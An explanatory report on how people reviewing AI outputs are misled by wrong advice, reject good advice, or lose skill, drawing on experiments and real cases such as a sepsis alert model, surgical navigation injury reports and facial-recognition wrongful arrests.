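The physicians believed the labels and also believed that the useless drug worked. In the first experiment, this harmed the patients with the "low" label. About 21 of the 30 would have recovered if a physician had treated them all, but at the average treatment rate only about 14 would have, compared with about 19 of the patients with the "high" label.

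The physicians created this difference in recoveries by treating one group more often, and the difference could have made the labels look right. The hospital in the radiotherapy example similarly made its model look accurate by withdrawing treatment. To find the error, the physicians needed to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were about 70% in both groups.

It was harder to discover that the second drug was useless, because that required comparing treated patients with untreated ones. On average, physicians left only six or seven of the "high" patients untreated, too few to reliably estimate how many recover without the drug.

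Vinas and colleagues point out that they didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and that the physicians probably assumed someone had. The study also left out everything else a doctor would normally know, such as the patient's history. In practice, doctors would have more reasons to doubt a wrong label, but they would rarely see a clear outcome within seconds of a decision.

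### Nurses with a misleading risk score

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which three of the university's engineers, Morey, Rayo and Woods, examined how the effect of advice changes with its quality. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10 after seeing the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions, they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care.

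*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well these ratings separated emergency patients from the others. Participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% loss means that their ratings no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger loss means that they were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

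The AI did badly on some cases that the participants handled easily without it. Human reviewers should be most useful on such cases, but when the participants saw the AI's misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. Adding annotations that highlighted relevant data did not significantly change the result.

This study is especially informative because it covers a range of cases. If it had reported only an average, gains on the other predictions could have hidden the large losses on a few misleading ones. Nearly all of the participants were students, though the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

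### Where reviewers did better

Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller effect among pathology experts. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and then to estimate it again for the same images two weeks later with an AI's help. The AI had learned from one set of breast cancer images and made many genuine errors on images from elsewhere.

A common kind of DNA test requires a percentage of at least 25, so in practice it matters which side of that threshold the estimate falls on. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and caused one in the other 38, or about 7% of the 560. Earlier studies of other medical tasks found AI-caused mistakes at rates between 6% and 11%.

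The experts' estimates nevertheless became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A clinic that looked only at this figure would conclude that the AI was helping, although when the AI led experts to move an estimate across the 25% line, the change was more often wrong than right.

In half of the assessments, the experts had only ten seconds. They switched to a wrong answer as often as they did without the limit (19 times in each condition), but their wrong estimates were off by 28 points instead of 19. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who says 24% one week can easily say 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no second round without AI to show how often this happens.

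*Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* also reports a net gain. Forty-five eye doctors judged whether photographs showed glaucoma, and how severe it was. They got 48% right on their own and 60% right with an AI that was set to be wrong on 30% of the images. When the AI was wrong, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as their overall result without it. The doctors benefited from correct advice, apparently without losing much accuracy when the advice was wrong, although the two 48% figures cover different sets of images.

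### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its identification under extreme stress.

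Kahn and colleagues measured both mistakes in the same experiment. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

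In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice, so a commander who worried only about automation bias would have missed the more frequent error.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI may account for the cadets' better results. The cadets did take the adviser's testing into account, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. But they were also much better at the task itself, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has less need of advice, so task skill could explain much of the difference.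 The survey of the public also took place three years earlier, when fewer people had experience with AI tools.

Doctors also reject good advice, or at least fail to benefit from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a large language model, and some without. According to Sánchez, physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

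Doctors need to be able to tell good AI advice from bad, not simply defer to it more. Encouraging them to trust AI more, or less, does not give them that ability. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. About 70% of them chose to consult ChatGPT on fictitious cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those who received suggestions without errors.

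### Why the results differ so much

Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists got four out of five cases wrong when the advice was wrong. The pathology experts switched to a wrong answer in 7% of assessments, but the two figures are hard to compare. The radiologists' figure covers only cases where the advice was wrong, and it includes mistakes they might have made anyway. The pathologists' figure is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong.

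Suppose the pathology AI was on the wrong side of the 25% line in a quarter of the assessments, and the experts had been right on their own in 80% of those. The AI would then have been wrong in 112 assessments where the experts had been right, and 38 harmful switches would be a rate of 34%. The aircraft figures need a similar adjustment because they appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in about half of those. If only the trials with wrong advice were counted, the rate would be closer to 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

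Differences remain after such adjustments, and expertise probably explains some of them. More than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years of experience, and the more experienced ones relied less on the AI. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were unaffected by false markings. But experience did not change the results for heart sounds, and the physicians who believed a useless drug worked had been practising for nearly 11 years on average. Skill at the particular task may matter more than years in the profession, and nobody in the drug experiments had any experience with the disease, which was fictional.

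Task difficulty matters for a similar reason. A person who finds a heart murmur hard to hear has little basis for questioning the AI's answer. In the pathology study, experts who were more confident in their first estimates relied less on the AI. This can lead to errors if confidence does not match accuracy, as happened with the heart sounds.

Reviewers should also be more likely to catch an error that is easy to see. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide, so wrong advice contradicted something they could see. In the aneurysm study, the false markings were on real features that resemble aneurysms, so readers had to know how to tell the two apart. But a visible clue is not always enough. The mismatched pictures did not reliably lead physicians to override the AI, and the nurses had vital signs in front of them that contradicted the AI's predictions.

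Most of these experiments showed participants a wrong answer, so they provide more evidence about errors of commission than of omission. But Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, even though the readers could see the image.

The effect of higher stakes is largely a guess, because none of these experiments put a real patient or aircraft at risk, and the cadets' reward for taking part was 0.1% of their course marks. A doctor who might harm someone may check more carefully, but she may also find it safer to agree with a tool her hospital has approved, or have less time to disagree with it.

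### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

If reviewers caught most of a tool's errors and accepted most of its good advice, the two together should do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better than the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed people.

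This pattern fits the example of the doctor and the tool. A doctor who is better than the tool probably also knows better when to ignore it. If the tool is better than the doctor, she will often be wrong when she overrides it.

Requiring a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two working alone is a demanding standard. A hospital that won't let the AI work alone will want to know whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually did better with AI. A tool can therefore be worth having even when its human reviewers remove some of its advantage over unaided people.

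*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of 74 studies, argues that the pessimistic average partly reflects how researchers design their experiments. In most of the studies, participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies where participants found out how their decisions had turned out. But the studies also differed in other ways, so the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

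Vinas and colleagues told physicians the outcome after every decision, but this did not correct the physicians' beliefs. This may be because a recovery after treatment could be due to the drug or to chance, and doesn't show whether the AI's label was right. A radiologist who learns that a biopsy found no cancer in an area the AI had marked gets much clearer feedback on the AI.

Some doctors draw a more radical conclusion from results like these. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and physician-controlled combinations of the two at five cognitive medical tasks. That forecast depends on AI becoming good enough that human corrections do more harm than good. The heart-sound experiment illustrates the risk of removing physicians, since the last ten answers would all have been wrong if the AI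 had worked alone.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task herself to recognise a mistake in it. If she uses a tool for long enough, she may lose some of that ability.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics began using it routinely and some after. Sánchez reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% before routine use to 22.4% after.

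If the later figure reflects a loss of skill, that loss led doctors working without the AI to find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. It would affect patients whenever the system was out of service or a doctor moved to a clinic without one. It would also weaken the doctors' review of the AI's output, since a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is less likely to notice one the AI misses.

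But the study compared two periods and had no group of clinics that went without AI throughout. Other changes between the periods, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed to the drop. Chance also makes the size of the drop uncertain. If about half of the examinations fell in each period, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

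Even if the loss is real, a clinic that uses AI may still find more adenomas than before. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 points when it is on, about the gain in one of the trials that Sánchez reviews, and routine use lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. The clinic will then find more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than 40% of its examinations. This figure is rough because the two numbers come from different groups of doctors and patients.

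Doctors who learn with AI may also gain skill from it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors who had trained with AI and those who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors did better on measures of quality. The study used past records and included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily account for the difference. Still, it suggests that the effect may depend on when a doctor starts using the tool. A beginner may learn what an adenoma looks like from the AI's markings, while an experienced doctor who already knows may search less hard.

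Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform both with and without AI. A clinic could do this by switching the system off for a random sample of examinations. Doctors would miss some findings in those patients that they would have caught with the system on, but the clinic would learn whether its doctors' own detection rate was falling.

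## Does it matter how and when the result is shown?

Changing what reviewers see can limit the harm from errors they miss. Lawton and colleagues recommend that, for now, medical AI tools give clinicians information without recommending a treatment. A doctor who receives only a risk score still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that something is wrong. Experiments give this idea some support, but they also show that false information can do serious harm even without a recommendation.

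### Pilots with an unreliable ice detector

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both lead to a stall, but they require roughly opposite responses. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested two displays that could help a pilot respond correctly. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display showed what to do about it.

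The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, who flew 20 simulated landing approaches. One group had the status display, another had the command display, and the third had neither. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose project was developing the icing system, report that 16 of the approaches involved ice and that the displayed information was right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped when the information was right. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without one. The loss was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

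Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time with no display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They don't report the two displays separately. If these rates held across all the approaches, pilots with a display would have stalled about 39% of the time, more often than those without one. The information would have had to be accurate about 83% of the time for the two stall rates to be equal.

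A status display may have misled pilots because they had little to check it against. In a survey by the same project, 93% of 386 airline pilots said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit.

Bragg and colleagues conclude that the better display depends on the situation. If a pilot has to act immediately, a command may be worth the risk that it is sometimes wrong. If there is more time, or a wrong action would be very dangerous, they favour the status display.

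### From analysing to choosing

The pilots' results fit a pattern that human-factors researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had helped to test it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

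Few of those experiments reported the size of their effects. The meta-analysis therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average agreement was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task themselves.

Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. Their averages were more extreme, at 0.68 and −0.90. This seems to support tools that only inform, because the loss after a failure was greatest when the automation also helped to choose the action.

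The support is weaker than it looks, because the figure of −0.90 comes from only the two experiments, out of six, that measured performance after a breakdown. A breakdown also differs from an incorrect report, because people usually know they have to take over when automation stops. The school security software in Baltimore County was still running when it flagged a crisp packet as a gun.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the plant's state and handled failures no worse.

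Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure in this test was a valve that didn't close. The software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the software is wrong. They also point out that the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved. But they accept that the 2014 analysis included little evidence from professionals in realistic settings, and that the question remains open in those settings. The advantage of status displays over command displays is therefore plausible but has not been shown to hold generally.

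### Six ways to support a clinician

Lawton and colleagues compared a wider range of arrangements, six in all, in their Shared CAIRE project. Twenty-one clinicians each tried three of them in simulated consultations with actors about whether to start insulin or have a caesarean section.

| What the AI did | How clinicians reacted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One said there was more freedom without it |
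| Recommended a treatment | Some found it too black and white |
| Gave information only | They generally preferred this, but some wanted to know where the figures came from |
| Gave information and a recommendation | Some felt it oversimplified the case or overlooked the patient's feelings |
| Agreed a decision with the patient, for the clinician to approve or reject | All of them chose to see the patient first |
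| Talked with the patient, then gave the clinician the conversation and a recommendation | Some found the conversation too long to search for useful information |

Clinicians liked having statistics ready because they could not remember them all, but a recommendation could make them doubt themselves. In one case, the AI recommended a vaginal birth although the patient had a type of scar that is a recognised reason to avoid one. The clinician disagreed, but kept wondering whether the AI had detected something she had missed.

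In the last two arrangements, the patient talked to the AI before the clinician did. One clinician, who disagreed with the AI's plan to put a pregnant patient on insulin, felt as if the decision had already been made and had to be undone. Delaying the AI's advice is not a simple solution, because physicians in the heart-sound experiment who judged each recording before seeing the advice still switched to wrong answers.

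These reactions show which arrangements clinicians were comfortable with, but not which led to the fewest errors. Lawton and colleagues don't report error rates for each arrangement. They deliberately made some of the recommendations wrong, but describe no such errors in the information-only version. The clinicians may therefore have been comparing unreliable recommendations with reliable statistics. The clinicians might have been less happy with the statistics if some had been wrong, as the pilots' information was.

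The actors could say less about the arrangements because the clinicians usually didn't tell them that an AI was involved. Most trusted the clinician and so didn't mind, but a few wondered what else they hadn't been told.

Lawton and colleagues also warn that an information tool can become a recommender after a hospital has bought it. If the hospital links a diagnostic tool to a protocol that requires a particular treatment for each diagnosis, the tool's output effectively determines the treatment, even though the software is the same.

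### The images nobody opens

A tool that only ranks cases can still determine which ones people review. Suppose a forest agency receives 1,000 satellite images a week, 20 of which show illegal clearing. Its staff can review only 100, so they open the 100 that the tool scored highest. Those include 16 of the 20 images that show clearing, so nobody reviews the other 4.

The ranking helps a lot, because 100 images picked at random would have contained only two clearings on average. But the other four clearings are among the 900 images that nobody opens. Even a perfect reviewer can't find them, because the tool has in effect decided that those images don't need human review.

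The missed clearings may also have something in common. Suppose five of the 20 clearings are on hillsides, where shadows lower the tool's scores, and those five include all four missed clearings. The agency will find every clearing on flat land but only one of the five on hillsides. Hillside clearing will then look rare in its records. If the developer retrains the tool on the reviewed images, the training data will include almost no hillside clearings.

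The cut-off in this example depends on how many images arrive and how many the staff have time to open. Nobody has set it by weighing missed clearings against wasted reviews. If 2,000 images arrive the following week, staff may not open an image that would have made the top 100 in a normal week.

The agency could look for missed clearings by checking ten images from further down the list each week instead of the ten lowest-ranked images in its top 100. If it picked those ten at random, it would find a missed clearing about once every five months. If it suspected a problem on hillsides and about 90 hillside images were outside the top 100, picking ten of those each week would find one about every two weeks. Random checks can still reveal problems that nobody suspected, but they take much more time when the target is rare.

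A reviewer never sees the images that a filter leaves out, so they can't catch its mistakes the way a clinician can reject a bad recommendation. A buyer might underestimate this risk because filtering counts as an early stage of automation.

### When people stop responding to alarms

If a tool flags too many cases, people may respond more slowly or stop responding after enough false alarms, so they miss some of the real cases. Bragg and colleagues note that experience with a system can make pilots disregard it even when they should follow it.

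To see how this could affect a fire service, suppose that dispatchers respond to the same share of alarms as have turned out to be real in the past. If half of the alarms were real, they respond to half of the new ones. The share of fires that they respond to is then

sensitivity × precision.

The table applies this to a fire detector with two possible thresholds. The looser threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the stricter one gives 70% and 99.8%.

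| Share of image tiles with fire | Threshold | Precision | Fires that get a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Looser | 48% | 43% |
| 1% | Stricter | 78% | 55% |
| 0.1% | Looser | 8% | 7% |
| 0.1% | Stricter | 26% | 18% |

In both cases, the less sensitive setting gets crews to more fires, because dispatchers take its alarms more seriously. A developer who compared only the sensitivities would choose the wrong setting for this fire service.

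People may also be slow to change how they respond. During a quiet season, when 0.1% of the tiles contain fires, dispatchers using the looser threshold learn that about one alarm in twelve is real. If an outbreak raises that share to 1%, nearly half of the alarms will be real. But until the dispatchers adjust, they will still respond to only about one alarm in twelve, when responding matters most.

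These percentages depend on the assumption about how dispatchers respond. None of the experiments with pilots, clinicians or cadets measured how responses to later alarms change as false ones accumulate. A dispatcher who can check each alarm on a camera in seconds may keep checking them all, while one who has to send a crew may stop responding sooner than the formula predicts. A fire service could test the assumption by recording how often and how quickly its staff respond as the share of real alarms changes.

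### Do explanations help people spot errors?

Developers sometimes add explanations, hoping users will notice when an output has a poor basis. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with a deliberately biased AI in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

According to Physician's Weekly, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of an image the model had relied on.

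Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, compared with no AI, when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues found that adding explanations did not restore their accuracy. On these figures, a tool would do more harm than good if more than about 28% of its predictions were biased in this way.

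According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to realise that the model is using it in place of evidence about the lungs, which takes some understanding of how such models go wrong as well as medical knowledge. Annotations made no significant difference for the nurses and nursing students either.

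Findings on explanations more generally are inconsistent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies. In some, people spent more time considering a recommendation when they also saw evidence against it. Another found no such benefit and suggested that the extra evidence only added mental work. Model cards, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use, reduced automation bias in one study but had no effect in others.

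Ziadeh and Knoche think that differences between users and tasks may explain some of these contradictions. Experts can often judge a case from the raw data, so they have less use for an explanation of a single recommendation and more for an account of how the model works overall. Ziadeh and Knoche also criticise researchers for testing too rarely with the tools' intended users.

Letting users adjust a tool may not solve the problem either. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a "customisation bias", in which people trust an output too much because they mistakenly believe it reflects their own knowledge.

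Showing users what a system is doing may also work better for some kinds of automation than for others. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped with automation of individual plant components, but they could not repeat the result with automation that carried out procedures itself.

### Stated uncertainty and abstention

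A tool could also warn users about doubtful outputs by stating how confident it is. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* notes that people often struggle to use percentages well, and suggests labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" confidence instead. A dispatcher could then send an engine for a high-confidence alarm and a ranger for a low-confidence one. This might also reduce false-alarm fatigue, because a false alarm labelled low-confidence need not make the dispatcher doubt other alarms.

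The labels help only if they are accurate. If alarms labelled "high" were right much less often in a new region than in testing, users might be worse off than with no label, because they would check those alarms less carefully.

Even an accurate statement of uncertainty may not help people who combine it badly with their own judgment. The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays became less accurate when those probabilities were in the middle of the range, so it might have been better not to show them the probabilities in those cases.

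A tool can abstain when its confidence is low, giving no answer and leaving the case to a person. This helps only if people do better on those cases without the tool's answer than with it. Suppose a tool has low confidence in 100 cases, and doctors who see its answers get 80 of the cases right. Abstaining prevents five errors if the doctors would get 85 right on their own, but causes ten more if they would get only 70 right. Their average accuracy over all cases isn't enough to predict which will happen, because the cases where the tool has low confidence may be unusually hard or unusually easy for people.

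A tool that abstains when it is unsure will still show the errors it makes with high confidence. Those errors may be harder to catch, because the remaining answers are more often right and reviewers may relax. Abstentions also need a distinct mark on the screen, or a doctor may mistake an unassessed scan for a healthy one.

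## What harm and what benefit have been recorded in real use?

Experiments with imaginary patients and aircraft show that wrong information can mislead reviewers. Real cases are harder to interpret because the records often show what a tool produced, or what happened to the people affected, but rarely how one led to the other.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and doctors can easily miss it early on. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

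In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) were sepsis cases. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76–0.83.

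The gap came largely from the reference data. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Singh describes Epic's analysis as based on a different definition, not as wrong. But a hospital would have misread Epic's figure if it took it to measure how well the model finds unrecognised sepsis.

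Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to screen broadly, and that doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases as it did at the lower one. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

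Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The model had flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Even if all 183 had benefited, staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one who did. That could be worthwhile if each assessment took two minutes, but probably not if it took half an hour.

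Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the average AUC at 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

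Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the first version. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

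The 60% also excludes 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available yet. Counting those patients, the alerts would have caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The two studies document that the alerts took up staff time, and that the second version took up less. Neither measured whether the alerts changed how many patients died. Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

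### Surgical navigation and the limits of injury reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations, but the surgeons do the cutting. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system.

A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about three years before the change. In the four years or so after it, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least ten people, mostly after the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case, a surgeon punctured the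 base of a patient's skull.

Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both have sued. Erin Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that the system "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. The same surgeon operated on the other patient, Donna Fernihough, 11 months later. She alleges in her lawsuit that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court's protective order covers some of the evidence.

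Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because the AI may not have produced the output in question. Acclarent describes the machine learning as recognising parts of the anatomy and plotting a short path between two points. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to work out with or without AI. The new software could have disturbed that function, but the reports cannot show whether it did.

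They also cannot show how often TruDi causes harm. The number of reports depends on several quantities, most of them unknown:

reports = operations × share in which the device causes harm × share of those that someone reports + reports of events the device did not cause

A total of 100 reports could come from 10,000 operations with harm in 1% of them and every case reported, or from a million operations with harm in 0.1% of them and one case in ten reported. The rate of harm is ten times as high in the first example. Reports about TruDi arrived roughly nine times as often after the change as before it, but if surgeons also used it nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Staff may also report more readily once a device has a bad reputation, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

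Under-reporting is probably worse for tools that inform than for devices that act. If a pump delivers the wrong dose, staff can see that it malfunctioned. If a surgeon relies on a wrong position shown by a tool, the operation may be recorded as a surgical error. If a tool fails to flag a tumour, there may be nothing to report until years later, when nobody remembers what was on the screen.

Even a specific complaint may not show whether the AI made an error. At least 16 reports claimed that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data and told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". By Medtronic's account, most of the 16 were not errors by the algorithm, but a doctor who couldn't see a rhythm the monitor had recorded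 was no better informed than if the monitor had missed it.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share is not a reliable measure of how many problems AI caused, because the person who files a report may not know the cause. Recalls are somewhat more informative, since they mean that someone decided a product needed correcting. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that makers are finding faults late, but a recall doesn't show that a patient was hurt.

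Injury reports are still useful as warnings. A cluster of complaints about instrument position is a good reason to test that function, even though nobody can calculate a risk from it.

### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of a suspect, often a frame from a security camera, with databases of mugshots and driving-licence photographs. The software returns photographs of people who look similar. Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence before arresting anyone.

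Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two children after a false facial recognition match. He was accused of stealing watches from a shop, but he was innocent. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* describes the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They also need independent evidence before they hold a line-up. The city paid Williams $300,000, according to Techdirt's *Detroit Man Secures $300,000 Payout For False Facial Recognition Arrest*.

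The ban on going straight to a line-up deals with an error that is easy to overlook, which is counting a suspect's resemblance to the thief twice. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the man the software found is the thief. A witness would pick the real thief from six photographs 80% of the time, and an ordinary innocent person one time in six. If the witness picks the matched man, a detective might reason that this is 4.8 times as likely if he is guilty, and raise the probability of guilt to 67%. But the software chose him because he looks like the thief. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the pick is only 1.3 times as likely if he is guilty, and the probability rises to just 36%.

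The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only check was a comparison of the two faces by an officer who already knew that the software had matched them.

According to a letter from her lawyers at the ACLU (2026), Kimberlee Williams lives in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but a detective there sought her arrest after a corporate investigator passed on a facial-recognition result. She spent months in jail before three counties dropped their charges. This is her lawyers' account, and they have an interest in blaming the police as well as the technology. But if she had never been to Maryland, a basic inquiry into her whereabouts should have raised serious doubts before anyone took her there.

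Police tend to say the fault lies outside the facial recognition software. In 2023 Detroit officers held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a robbery and carjacking. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the police chief blamed the line-up and said the software had done what it was designed to do. That may be true, since the software is designed to find similar faces. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Robert Williams, says police treated matches as a magic bullet. But he also blames the technology, which he says misidentifies Black people at higher rates. The three people Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a match were all Black.

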